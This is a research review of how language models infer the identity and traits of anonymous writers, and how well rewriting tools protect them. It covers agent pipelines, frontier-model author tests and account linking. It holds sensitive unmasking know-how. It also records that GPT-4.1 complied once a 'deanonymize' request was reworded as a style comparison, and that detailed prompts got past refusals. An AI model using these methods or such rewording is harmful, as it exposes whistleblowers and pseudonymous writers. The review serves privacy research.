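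They tried 160 combinations of language model, features and classifier. The best had an F1 score of 0.92 on essays and 0.77 on blog posts. When they counted only the disguised texts that had fooled an authorship classifier, the best scores rose to 0.95 and 0.83. On the essays, the best combination found 27 of 30 such texts and wrongly flagged none of 235 ordinary ones. The texts that protect a writer best against attribution may thus be the easiest to detect, probably because they are the most damaged.

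These scores somewhat overstate the threat. The team picked the best of the 160 combinations by their results on the test texts, and about half of the combinations had an average F1 of 0.72 or lower. Disguised texts also made up about a tenth of the test set, but they are presumably much rarer on a real platform. On blog posts, the best detector caught 83% of the successful disguises and wrongly flagged about 2% of ordinary posts. If a platform scanned 100,000 posts and 100 of them were disguised, the detector would catch about 83 but also flag about 2,000 ordinary ones. An employer investigating one anonymous complaint with thirty suspects wouldn't face so many false alarms.

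The average detection error rate was 72% for Mutant-X's texts and 7% for DS-PAN's. DS-PAN held up better against retraining but was much easier to detect, although the two studies used different versions of Mutant-X.

Chatbots write more smoothly than any of these programs, so a search for unlikely words should work less well on their rewrites. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compares 14 features of style in 45,000 texts by people and language models and in 273,420 texts that language models had edited. Text that a model wrote from scratch had a consistent style, but edited text did not, and its style wasn't simply a weaker version of the model's own. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) warns of "double erasure", where heavy rewriting makes a message hard both to attribute to its writer and to identify as AI-assisted. Even an attacker who detects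 a chatbot's rewriting would now learn less about the writer's motive, because so many people use chatbots simply to improve their writing.

### Attacking with a different model

A stronger model might still be able to guess the writer's traits after the model in an attack-and-edit loop no longer can. Several of the anonymizer studies tested the same kind of rewrite on more than one attacker, so their results can be used to check this.

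In tests of TRACE with GPT-4o as the editor, all six attackers, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o itself, kept between 32% and 38% of their original accuracy. The stronger attackers were more accurate both before and after the rewriting.

Duan and colleagues tested a larger gap in size. Their attacker, DeepSeek V3.2, is about 85 times as large as the Llama model that ran the loop, and they chose it partly because its low price makes large-scale attacks affordable. DeepSeek inferred about as little from Llama's rewrites as from its own, so using a weak model in the loop didn't leave the text open to a strong attacker. Llama's edits were so heavy that they probably removed clues it hadn't detected, along with much of the meaning.

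These averages can hide a trait that the first attacker was bad at guessing. Kim and colleagues and Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh both ran the loop with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same 723 comments by invented people. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh attacked the rewritten comments with GLM-5. Kim and colleagues call their attacker GPT-4, but their appendix names GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model. The table shows the share of correct guesses before and after rewriting.

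| Trait | Kim and colleagues' attacker | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 40.6% → 43.6% | 76.2% → 72.0% |
| Sex | 86.9% → 63.9% | 88.3% → 50.8% |
| Location | 46.3% → 10.6% | 47.0% → 6.7% |
| Occupation | 65.2% → 30.1% | 57.8% → 16.3% |
| All eight traits | 62.5% → 42.4% | 62.0% → 36.7% |

The two teams ran the loop separately, and possibly for different numbers of rounds, so small differences mean little. The result for location is reassuring, because both attackers lost most of their accuracy. The result for age is worrying, because GLM-5 got 72.0% of the ages right, while the first attacker got fewer than half. The loop had left most of the clues to age in place, but the first attacker couldn't use them, so a writer who tested against it alone might overestimate how well the rewritten comments hide age.

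Protection might also fail because a rewriter has only disguised the clues. GRASP reportedly did this when its training penalized only correct guesses, but the evidence that GLM-5 could still use the disguised clues is weak. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh compare that version of GRASP with the standard one after different numbers of rounds. After two rounds of each, GLM-5's accuracy on the hard texts was 43.0% for the version penalized only for correct guesses and 43.6% for the standard one. After three, it was 39.5% and 37.7%. These differences are too small to support the explanation, though it is plausible.

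Of the two small anonymizers, GRASP had a better overall score than SEAL on both sets of texts, whether the attacker was GLM-5, Qwen3 or GPT-OSS. A writer can therefore probably use these tests to choose the better tool, even if the tests can't be used to predict how much a later model will infer. None of the attackers was among the strongest models of late 2026.

### Using the attacker's reasoning against it

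Most of these attackers either count stylistic features or use a language model to assess the text. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, combine the two approaches in a method called SALA and test it on news articles. Their agent runs on GPT-4.1 and works in four steps.

1. It extracts the article's topic, date and likely publisher.
2. It searches for journalists who might have written the article, 20 by default, and collects samples of their work.
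3. Ordinary software measures the article and the samples on features such as word length, sentence length, punctuation and the share of words that occur only once. GPT-4.1 adds its own description of tone and style. The agent then puts both sets of values into a prompt and asks how likely it is that the same person wrote both.
4. It reviews which features contributed most to the match.

GPT-4.1 is unreliable without these measurements. When Zhang and Zhang had it compare articles directly, using only a few samples, it kept reporting large differences in style, even between two equally formal news reports.

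In the easier of the two tests, the attacker tries to identify articles by one target journalist, who wrote half of the test articles. With 500 samples of the journalist's work, SALA's F1 score was 0.827, compared with 0.681 for GPT-4.1 without the measurements. Random guessing would score about 0.5. SALA's score fell to 0.595 with three target journalists and to 0.363 with ten.

In the harder test, the attacker has only the article. When the agent relied on web searches, its 20 candidates included the true author in 1.2% of cases, and it never named the right person. When Zhang and Zhang then gave it a database of journalists and their past articles, the 20 candidates included the true author in 78.1% of cases, and the final top three did in 15.6%. A good archive thus made more difference than the method of comparison, so the agent would be much less of a threat to someone whose signed writing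 nobody has collected.

GPT-4.1's safety training was easy to bypass. The model typically refused requests to "deanonymize" an author, but it often complied when asked to compare an article's style with that of known authors.

The same agent can help the writer. The features from step 4 become instructions for GPT-4.1 to rewrite the article, for example by varying the sentence length or replacing a favorite technical term. The table compares this guided rewriting with a plain request to paraphrase.

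| Defense | One known target (F1) | Author unknown (true author in top three) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.827 | 15.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.762 | 3.5% |
| Guided rewriting | 0.561 | 1.2% |

Guided rewriting removed most of the attacker's advantage in both tests. Paraphrasing did surprisingly well when the author was unknown, but it gave little protection from an attacker who already suspected the right person. Whistleblowers usually face this second kind of attacker.

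But Zhang and Zhang tested these rewrites only on the attacker that had guided them, not on a different attacker or one trained on similar rewrites. The first tests of Mutant-X had the same limitation, and its protection mostly failed to carry over to other classifiers. SALA may also be unusually easy to mislead, because it measures different words, stopwords and punctuation marks as totals rather than rates. Shortening an article changes all three totals, even if the writer's habits stay the same. Zhang and Zhang checked the rewrites' meaning only with a similarity score.

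Tailoring the instructions to the writer seems worthwhile. *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025) found that asking a model to hide the author worked well for some people and barely at all for others. The researchers then calculated which features most helped a classifier recognize each writer and told the model to change those. This made attribution harder and the results more consistent across writers.

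### Style that small edits leave behind

If the loop's success depended mainly on its attacker, a more thorough attacker should produce safer text. Ebrahimi's master's thesis, *LLM-Based Adversarial Text Anonymization* (2026), tested this on 100 invented people from SynthPAI, with GPT-4o as both attacker and editor. It compared four attackers. The simplest looked only for explicit clues. The second used a single prompt to look for clues in the writing style as well. The other two split this work between two specialized prompts, run either in parallel or in sequence.

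After two rounds, the attacker's top three guesses included the true value in 24% to 27% of cases across all four designs, and no difference between designs was statistically significant. The explicit evidence shrank, but the stylistic signs largely remained. Ebrahimi concludes that the editor is the limiting component. It can replace a phrase but can't easily change a pattern that runs through the whole text.

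With only 100 people, the test could have missed a modest benefit. The loop's usual instruction to change as little as possible may also make it less effective, because an editor that follows it will keep the writer's rhythm and vocabulary even when the attacker has identified them as clues. Zhang and Zhang's guided rewriting changed the whole article and did much better, though it aimed to hide authorship rather than traits. Letting the editor rewrite freely may therefore help more than giving it a stronger attacker.

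### Released text and later attackers

All these experiments measure protection at one moment, but a post may stay online for decades. The case for expecting protection to decline over time has four premises:

1. Once other people have copied a text, its writer can't change or withdraw it.
2. An attacker can analyze a copy at any later date, as often as they like.
3. Today's methods of attack will still be available later, alongside better ones.
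4. Attackers will also have more material to compare the text with.

If A(t) is the accuracy of the best attack available in year t on a fixed text, it follows that

A(t + 1) ≥ A(t)

The writer, by contrast, had to choose a rewriter before releasing the text.

The first two premises are safe for public posts, but less so for a staff survey that the employer actually deletes. The third has good support. Mutant-X dates from 2019, and by 2022 researchers had used the same kind of classifier it was built to fool to undo nearly all of its effect on one set of blogs. As for the fourth, SALA's score against a single target rose from 0.674 with 10 samples of the journalist's work to 0.827 with 500, although it stopped improving at around 300.

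A(t) won't fall, but it may not rise much, because no attacker can recover information that the rewriting removed. Once the nurse has changed "Highers" to "exams", a better model can't get the Scottish word back. It can only infer more from what is left, such as the punctuation, or the age clues that GLM-5 used and an earlier attacker missed. New records can also turn a harmless detail into a clue. "My trip home was delayed again" reveals little by itself, but if the ferry company later publishes its cancellations, someone could compare them with the dates of the nurse's posts.

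Old posts often interest hardly anyone, and some of what they reveal goes out of date. A nurse who has since moved and retired loses little if a model works out where they used to live and work. But their birthplace and the fact that they wrote the post won't change. Interest can also grow, for example if the writer runs for office.

The reply also assumes that an attack takes effort. An attack is worthwhile when

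p × v > c

where p is the chance of success, v is what the answer is worth to the attacker and c is the cost. Profiling a Reddit user with GPT-4 cost about 4 cents in 2023, so with a 50% chance of success, the answer needs to be worth only a little over 8 cents. Finding a name used to cost far more. Schneier on Security's *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (2026) quotes researchers who point out that it once took human investigators to search and reason from clues. According to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, an AI agent can now do in minutes what would take a dedicated investigator hours. At such prices, an attacker doesn't need to be interested in any particular post and can search a whole archive.

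Rewriters have clearly improved too, from programs that swapped single words to models that can rebuild a text. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) describes a prompt that tells a model to write a new post from a bullet-point summary, in the style of sample posts. This should remove more of the style that is spread throughout a text than changing a few phrases would. A new method may also defeat attackers who haven't trained on its output, as DS-PAN defeated the classifier trained on Mutant-X. But an attacker who keeps a copy of the text can train on the method's output once the method is public.

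Better rewriters mainly help with texts that people haven't released yet. Writers can also replace their old posts with improved rewrites, which will protect them from anyone who collects the posts afterwards. But someone who saved the originals can still use them, and could compare the two versions to see which details the writer wanted to hide.

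## Frontier models tested on real unsigned text

Zhang and Zhang's agent could identify an unknown journalist only with a database of past articles. The strongest language models may not need one, because their training data includes much of the public web. A model trained on enough of someone's signed writing might identify that person as the author of a new text without any comparison samples.

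### A columnist's test

The journalist Kelsey Piper tests each new model by pasting in unpublished drafts and asking who wrote them. Piper (2026), in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 identified Piper from 125 words of a column about a Ukrainian television series. ChatGPT guessed the prolific blogger Matt Yglesias, and Gemini guessed another, Scott Alexander. Opus also identified Piper as the author of a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a 15-year-old college application essay. To check that account information wasn't revealing the author, Piper repeated the test through the API, the programmers' interface, and on a friend's computer.

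Other people had mixed results. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), the journalist Tom Chivers repeated the test successfully with a passage from his 2019 book, which may well have been in Claude's training data. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel. *Claude knows who you are* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Claude reliably identified a far less prominent blogger. One of Piper's readers at first got the wrong names, mostly from a list of favorite writers in the reader's chatbot settings. After the reader removed the list, Claude kept answering "Kelsey Piper" instead.

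Claude failed to identify the writers of passages by Piper's friends who publish little under their own names. But for one friend, it guessed two other members of the same private chat group, one of them Piper. A wrong answer can therefore still point toward the writer's social circle, and it can put a friend who didn't write the text under suspicion.

Opus 4.8, which followed in May, did worse. In *Claude doesn't know who you are*, the blogger whom Opus 4.7 had recognized reports more refusals and no correct guesses. Commenters disagreed about whether Anthropic had trained the model to hide the ability or weakened it by accident. One commenter got names only after four rounds of persuasion, and the correct name wasn't among the first twenty, although Opus 4.8 had recognized the same author from another text.

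These trials mostly involve people who write a lot in public, and those who got a dull result had less reason to post about it. The trials show that the ability exists, but not how common it is.

### One text, no search and no list of candidates

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, on 18,677 texts. In each trial, a model received one text and instructions to list its evidence, name the author and state its confidence. The model had no web access, candidate list or writing samples.

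The models could not have memorized who wrote these texts. Two of the six collections were reviews whose writers' names had never been public. The larger contains 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people for ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. One researcher, who had co-chaired the conference's program, ran those experiments alone so that the others would not see the reviews. The smaller contains 398 reviews that six researchers contributed from their own files. The other four collections contain texts that appeared online after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026.

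The team removed names, bylines and biographical notes but left indirect clues, such as a reviewer's citations of their own work. The table shows how often each model named the right person or account.

| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
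| Contributed private reviews | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Language-technology papers | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Public reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |

The models had no list of names to choose from, so blind guessing would almost never succeed, and nearly all of this accuracy comes from the texts. The scoring was slightly lenient in places. For papers, naming any co-author counted as correct. For the ICML reviews, a match counted even if the first name was shortened or the middle name was missing. With exact matching, Fable's score on the reviews falls to 50.2%.

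The ICML reviews are the best evidence about anonymity, because the reviewers expected to stay anonymous and mostly publish research under their own names. The Reddit result is harder to apply. Each comment came from an account whose other comments are public, and the model had to name that account, not the person behind it. This resembles posting under a familiar username and then leaving an unsigned text elsewhere. The test doesn't cover someone who keeps a second account for one sensitive subject and probably writes about different things there.

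The Reddit comments were also at least 200 words long, and the most active users supplied more of them. Fable named 26% of the 860 users at least once. It recognized 79% of comments in a C++ programming forum but only 13% in an anthropology forum, perhaps because AI companies train on more text about programming.

The attack is more accurate when the model has a list of candidates. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable the 3,672 names on the conference's public reviewer list, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84% because some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so Fable identified the writers of about nine in ten reviews by listed reviewers.

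### Separating good guesses from bad ones

Fable named the wrong person, or nobody, for nearly three quarters of the public texts (the stories, papers, Reddit comments and public reviews). But an attacker can largely tell from Fable's stated confidence which answers are right, so these failures protect writers less than they otherwise would. Fable stated a confidence of 25% or higher in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. These answers contain about four fifths of all its correct identifications. An attacker with many texts can ignore the remaining answers, only about 7% of which were right.

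The models rarely made confident mistakes. Wrong names given with at least 80% confidence made up 0.3% of Fable's answers, 3.3% of Gemini 4 Argon's and 5.1% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, averaging 43% when only 5% of its answers were right.

A writer who tests a draft before releasing it should run the test more than once. Over five runs on the Reddit comments, Fable was right every time for 25% of them and wrong every time for 63%. For the other 12%, it was right in some runs and wrong in others, so a single wrong answer could falsely reassure the writer.

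Fable also identified writers more often from longer texts. It named the author for 4 of the 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of the 30 stories over 4,000 words. Among the contributed private reviews, it identified the reviewer for 68% of ordinary reviews but 31% of meta-reviews, which are much shorter summaries of others' reviews. Two people wrote all of the meta-reviews, so some of that difference may come from the writers rather than the length. Shortening a text probably helps, but Piper's 125 words show that it can't protect a writer whose style the model has learned very well.

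### Writers the models know

How much a person has published predicts their risk better than anything in the text. Desai and colleagues counted how often each Reddit user posted in the same forum over a year.

| Posts and comments in the forum | Comments tested | Named by Fable 5.2 | Named by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
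| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

Fiction follows the same pattern. Fable recognized 4% of stories by authors with no profile on the book-rating site Goodreads and all 34 stories by authors with more than 10,000 ratings there.

The researchers also asked each model to rate its familiarity with a name or username from 0 to 3, without showing it any text. Fable recognized 76% of ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and none by people it rated 0. On Reddit, Opus's ratings were better than the accounts' recent activity at predicting which accounts it would identify.

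Writers can try this themselves by asking a model to rate how familiar it is with the name they usually publish under. A high rating is a clear warning, but a low one is less reassuring, because more than half of Argon's correct answers on Reddit (70 out of 126) came from accounts it had rated as mostly unfamiliar.

Extra computing time also helps models identify some people who are only slightly familiar to them. The team ran Fable at different levels of reasoning effort, which control how long a model works before answering. For Reddit accounts that Fable rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest level to 38% at the highest. For very familiar accounts, it stayed just under 90%. The first figure rests on only 19 accounts, but all three models in this experiment gained most on slightly familiar people. Newer models also help the attacker. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released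 about seven weeks after Opus 5.5, named nearly twice as many Reddit accounts.

A model that recognizes a writer may also be able to impersonate them. Given only a username and a forum, Opus wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 accounts. It attributed at least one of the imitations to the target for 45% of the accounts it both knew and had recognized from real comments. It did so for none of the accounts it neither knew nor had recognized. Zeng and Nini's verification methods mostly rejected GPT-4o's imitations, and nobody has shown that Opus's would fool such methods or a human reader. Still, a writer who asks a chatbot to imitate somebody else might cast suspicion on a real person.

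### Clues in what a text says

In one public review for the journal *Nature Sustainability*, the reviewer mentions being "primarily a wellbeing researcher". Fable named the right person, with a stated confidence of 27%. It cited that phrase, the reviewer's specialist argument about economic growth and happiness, and British spelling with slightly foreign syntax. A rewriter can easily change the spelling and syntax, and can delete the self-description if it detects it. But removing the argument would defeat the purpose of the review.

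Citations can be even more revealing. Only 106 of the 1,559 public reviews cite the reviewer's own work, but Fable identified 80% of those reviewers, compared with 17% of the others. An anonymous reviewer should probably leave such citations out or hide them among citations of other people's work.

Two further tests measured how much Opus could infer from the subject alone. The first used 34 recent papers that Pangram, a program for detecting AI-written text, labeled as human writing. The researchers asked Opus to name two people who worked on each paper's problem. At least one was a co-author for 12% of the papers when Opus saw only five keywords, and for 53% when it saw only the title and abstract. When Opus saw the full text and was asked who had written it, the figure was 76%, so most of what it needed was already in the title and abstract.

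A review's subject reveals little about the reviewer, because it is somebody else's work. Opus identified the reviewer 2% of the time from only the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% of the time from the review itself. The useful clues must therefore lie in the reviewer's own remarks and phrasing.

It is less clear whether the clues a model lists are the ones it used. Piper found some of the explanations absurd. For example, ChatGPT said the teenage application essay was clearly by someone who would grow up to explain complex policy ideas. Desai and colleagues had Argon check 5,414 factual claims from four models' explanations against web searches, and it found support for 96%. But a claim can be true of a person without being the reason the model named them. A defense that asks a model for its evidence and then removes that evidence may therefore leave in whatever identified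 the writer.

### Disguising the style and testing again

Desai and colleagues also tested rewriting by telling Argon to make each author's style less identifiable while keeping the content and meaning. Argon rewrote every text twice, and Opus and Argon then tried to name the author from each rewrite. The table gives the average for the two rewrites. The last column shows how much of Opus's original accuracy the rewriting removed.

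| Texts | Argon as attacker | Opus as attacker | Share of Opus's accuracy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributed private reviews | 40.7% → 14.9% | 41.2% → 15.6% | 62% |
| Reddit comments | 10.0% → 6.9% | 16.8% → 10.4% | 38% |
| Public reviews | 23.5% → 15.2% | 20.8% → 14.8% | 29% |
| Stories | 18.6% → 15.8% | 20.1% → 16.4% | 19% |
| Papers | 31.7% → 25.0% | 34.7% → 31.4% | 10% |

Rewriting helped with every kind of text, but the benefit varied widely. Opus identified who wrote 41 papers before rewriting and 37 afterwards. This fits the result for titles and abstracts. A faithful rewrite of a paper has to keep the same method and findings, and Opus can often identify the researchers from those alone. A rewritten story likewise keeps its plot and setting.

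Identification accuracy fell much more on the private reviews, probably partly because it had depended more on phrasing. Citations may also explain some of the difference. About a third of Opus's correct answers on public reviews came from the few that cite the reviewer's own work, and a rewriter told to preserve content would presumably keep those citations. The private result also depends on only six people. Two senior researchers were much easier to recognize than the other four, so the drop may largely reflect how well Argon disguised those two researchers' writing habits.

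Rewriting also gave well-known authors less protection. Opus rated the author as very familiar for 34 stories. It named the correct author for 32 of these stories before rewriting and for an average of 27.5 afterwards.

Argon rewrote each text once, using the same general instruction for every writer. It had neither an attacker's guesses, which the editing model in an iterative anonymizer receives, nor advice about the particular writer's habits, which made Zhang and Zhang's guided rewriting much better than a plain paraphrase. A more careful rewriter might therefore do better, especially if the writer let it remove revealing content.

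A better attacker might also recover some of the lost accuracy. Opus and Argon were static attackers that received the same prompt as before. Desai and colleagues do not report testing Fable, their strongest model, as an attacker on rewritten text, and they did not rewrite the ICML reviews. If rewriting reduced Fable's accuracy on Reddit by the same proportion as Opus's, Fable would still name the accounts behind about 19% of the rewritten comments, which is more than Opus managed on the originals.

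Fable identified the writer much less often when AI had written the text more or less from scratch. It named the reviewer for 45% of the public reviews that Pangram labeled human, 24% of those it labeled mixed and 3.5% of those it labeled AI. For papers, the figures were 85%, 41% and 13%. This suggests that having a model write a new text from a few points hides the writer's identity better than having it revise a finished one. But these writers chose whether to use AI. Those who did may be less well known, and a review that a chatbot wrote may contain fewer of the reviewer's own ideas, so the comparison can't show how much the AI's wording protected them.

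### What the companies behind the models could block

Unlike the writer, the company that runs the attacker's model can control it. Fable gave no answer for 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used the API, and for 323 when they used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

They ran Fable by both routes on 500 Reddit comments, oversampling comments by familiar users. They either used their usual detailed prompt or simply asked which user wrote the comment.

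| Prompt and route | Named someone | Named the right account | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, API | 296 | 157 | 77 |
| Plain question, Claude Code | 34 | 22 | 443 |
| Detailed prompt, API | 480 | 181 | 16 |
| Detailed prompt, Claude Code | 291 | 145 | 199 |

Switching from the API to Claude Code removed 86% of the correct identifications with the plain question, but only 20% with the detailed prompt. The 86% reduction is larger than rewriting achieved on any kind of text, and it required no effort from the writers. The experiment doesn't explain why the switch had such a large effect, since the team had replaced Claude Code's own instructions and turned off its tools. It does show that a company can offer a model that usually declines to identify anonymous writers, at least when someone asks the plain question.

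The refusals mostly cited the harm of naming the wrong person, and much less often privacy. Concern about misidentification is reasonable, because Fable's answers are usually wrong for people unfamiliar to it, and an angry employer might still act on a wrong name.

Refusals would deter a curious manager more than a determined investigator, who can use the API or improve the prompt. Companies also can't enforce refusals on models that anyone can download. The only such model in this test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, answered correctly for 5% of the Reddit comments, so for now most of the danger comes from models whose owners could restrict them. Writers also can't assume that a refusal will last. Whatever made Opus 4.8 so unhelpful in May, Opus 5.5 named people readily in September.

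### What ordinary AI editing does to a writer's voice

Most people who run a text through a chatbot want it to read better and aren't thinking about anonymity. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*) examines how such editing affects the signs of who wrote a text. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish human writing with neutral instructions, such as to rephrase it or correct the grammar.

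Rewriting made the texts more alike. For stories from Reddit and abstracts of computer science papers, the statistically significant reductions in the variance of writing complexity ranged from 21% to 50%. In one exception, Llama 3's grammar corrections made the abstracts slightly more varied, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Sourati and colleagues then used texts by people who had answered questionnaires about themselves or whose traits were otherwise on record. They trained classifiers on the original texts and tested them on the polished versions. The last column shows how much of the classifiers' advantage over random guessing disappeared.

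| Trait | F1, original | F1, polished | F1, random guess | Advantage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Sex | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

Polishing removed roughly a third to a half of the classifiers' advantage for most traits, even though no one had asked for privacy. The result for age is weaker than it looks, because the classifiers could barely infer age from the original texts. The classifiers were also simple and static. A large language model would use more of the content, and an adaptive attacker could learn which differences survive polishing.

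Some differences between writers survive polishing. In the original texts, women used more negative emotion words and more social words than men. Polishing nearly erased the difference in negative emotion words but left most of the difference in social words. Writers who scored high on a measure of concern for purity still used more words about religion, as one would expect if the models change wording more than subject matter.

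Polishing also made the classifiers more likely to mistake writers for older people, men and Democrats, and to rate them as less empathetic and less outgoing. The protection is therefore uneven. A young Republican woman may become harder to recognize as one, while an older Democratic man gets little protection because the errors lean toward his own traits. As with planted false clues, a reader who acts on the wrong impression can hurt the writer. Sourati and colleagues worry about hiring, and about therapists who look for signs of depression in how someone writes.

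The usual scores hardly reflect what the writer loses. In 87% of cases, the similarity between the original and polished text was above 0.95 out of 1. In one example, a story about a prisoner tied to a chair, the straps give "nothing but a dull creak" at every jerk. A rewrite for concision omits the leather, the wood and the dull sound. In a rewrite in academic style, the straps squeak "during attempted movement" and "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained".

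Piper expects that people who want to stay anonymous will have to write in a very different style or let AI rewrite all their prose, and dislikes the second option. An employee reporting a broken safety valve may not mind sounding different, but for an essayist or a novelist it defeats the purpose of writing.

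## Protecting a person who writes many texts

People who want to stay anonymous usually write more than once. A nurse who posts about night shifts for three years may leave hundreds of comments under one username, and an attacker can read them together. A rewriter that works well on individual comments may still fail to protect the nurse, because it may miss a revealing clue in one comment, and weak clues from many comments add up.

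### How small risks add up

Suppose that each rewritten text still has a 5% chance of exposing its writer, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of n texts exposes the writer is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The total risk is 40% for 10 texts and 92% for 50. To keep it at 5% for 50 texts, a rewriter would have to lower the risk per text to about 0.1%.

An attacker can also succeed when no single text gives the writer away. Suppose that there are 1,000 equally likely candidates, and that each text is 1.5 times as probable if the true author wrote it as if any other candidate did. This is weak evidence. With only two candidates, it would let the attacker pick the right one 60% of the time. But the ratios multiply, so after n texts the attacker can give the true author a probability of

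1.5ⁿ / (1.5ⁿ + 999)

| Texts | Probability given to the true author |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% |
| 10 | 5.5% |
| 20 | 77% |
| 30 | 99.5% |

If a better rewriter lowers the ratio to 1.2, the attacker needs about 45 texts instead of 20 to be 77% sure. Differential privacy has the same problem, because the privacy budgets of separate texts add up. Fifty texts with an ε of 0.1 each have a total ε of 5, which allows an attacker to choose correctly between two equally likely writers up to 99.3% of the time.

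A person's texts are not independent, so the true risk can be lower or higher than a calculation that assumes independence would give. Ten comments about the same ferry provide little more evidence than one, so multiplying their ratios would make the attacker too confident. Risk can also be concentrated in a few people, since frontier models recognize much of what some well-known writers publish and almost nothing by obscure ones. In the extreme case, 5% of people are exposed by every text they write and the other 95% are never exposed. The average risk per text is still 5%, but writing more doesn't increase anyone's risk.

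On the other hand, texts that are harmless individually can be revealing in combination. If the nurse mentioned the night shifts, the ferry and the daughter's exams in three different comments, a test that scored each comment separately would rate them all safe.

Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, measured how much easier it is to identify people from several posts than from one, using Reddit posts about financial hardship by 250 people. They made two bundles of posts for each person and had LUAR, a neural model that compares writing, match one bundle to the other. The right person was among LUAR's top eight guesses 46% of the time with one post per bundle, 81% with two and 98% with four. If the second post had only given LUAR another independent chance, the 46% would have risen to just 70%. LUAR did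 better partly because it pools evidence across posts, although the bundle it was comparing them with also had twice as much text.

The same trend holds for personal traits. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that its agents infer more about a person, and can identify that person more easily, as they analyze more of the person's activity.

### Linking accounts automatically

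In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues present a pipeline that summarizes accounts before linking them so it can search a very large number of candidates.

1. **Extract.** A language model reads a person's posts and summarizes what they reveal, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. **Search.** An embedding model turns each summary into a list of numbers, and the program finds the candidates with the most similar summaries.
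3. **Reason.** A language model picks the best match from this shortlist or declines to pick one. In some tests, a stronger model then checks the match.
4. **Calibrate.** The program ranks the matches by the model's stated confidence, or by having a model compare them in pairs, and keeps only those above a threshold.

Each result is the pipeline's recall at a chosen level of precision. Recall is the share of people whom the pipeline matches correctly, and precision is the share of its matches that are right. A stricter threshold raises precision and lowers recall.

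One test used 987 LinkedIn profiles to search for the same people's accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. These people had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from Hacker News, but a language model removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test. At 90% precision, recall was 68% with 1,000 candidate accounts and 55% with all 89,000. No other test had higher recall than 68%. An older method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, had a recall of 0.1%.

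Another test used 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films. The task was to match each user's activity in the main film forum to their activity in smaller ones, using only the films they mentioned, their estimated ratings and the dates. Recall at 90% precision was 8.5% overall, but it rose from 3.1% for users who mentioned one film in both places to 48.1% for those who mentioned ten or more in both. People can therefore become identifiable through their tastes, even if they never mention their home or job.

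The last test split each person's Reddit comments by date, with a one-year gap between the halves. At 99% precision, the pipeline matched about a third of 5,000 people among 10,000 candidates. This resembles abandoning an account and later opening a new one. However, both halves came from the same account, and someone who starts again to hide would probably avoid some of their old subjects.

In these tests, every person had a match to find, whereas most people on a large forum have no second account for the attacker to discover. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, an attacker could still find about 9% of those people at 90% precision. They calculate precision as

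πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of people who have a match, R is recall, W is the share of those people whom the attack links to the wrong account, and F is the share of people without a match whom it links to anyone at all. With π = 0.0001 and R = 0.09, a precision of 90% requires F to be no more than about one in a million. The test included only 5,000 people without a match, far too few to measure such a low rate. If the true rate were one in 5,000, precision would be about 4%. The claim that the attack works when matches are extremely rare is therefore poorly supported, though the results for people who do have a match stand.

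The team also gave summaries of 338 Hacker News users to an agent that could search the web. It named 226 of them correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of one to four dollars per user. These users had linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so they were presumably not trying hard to hide, and a careful pseudonymous writer should be harder to find.

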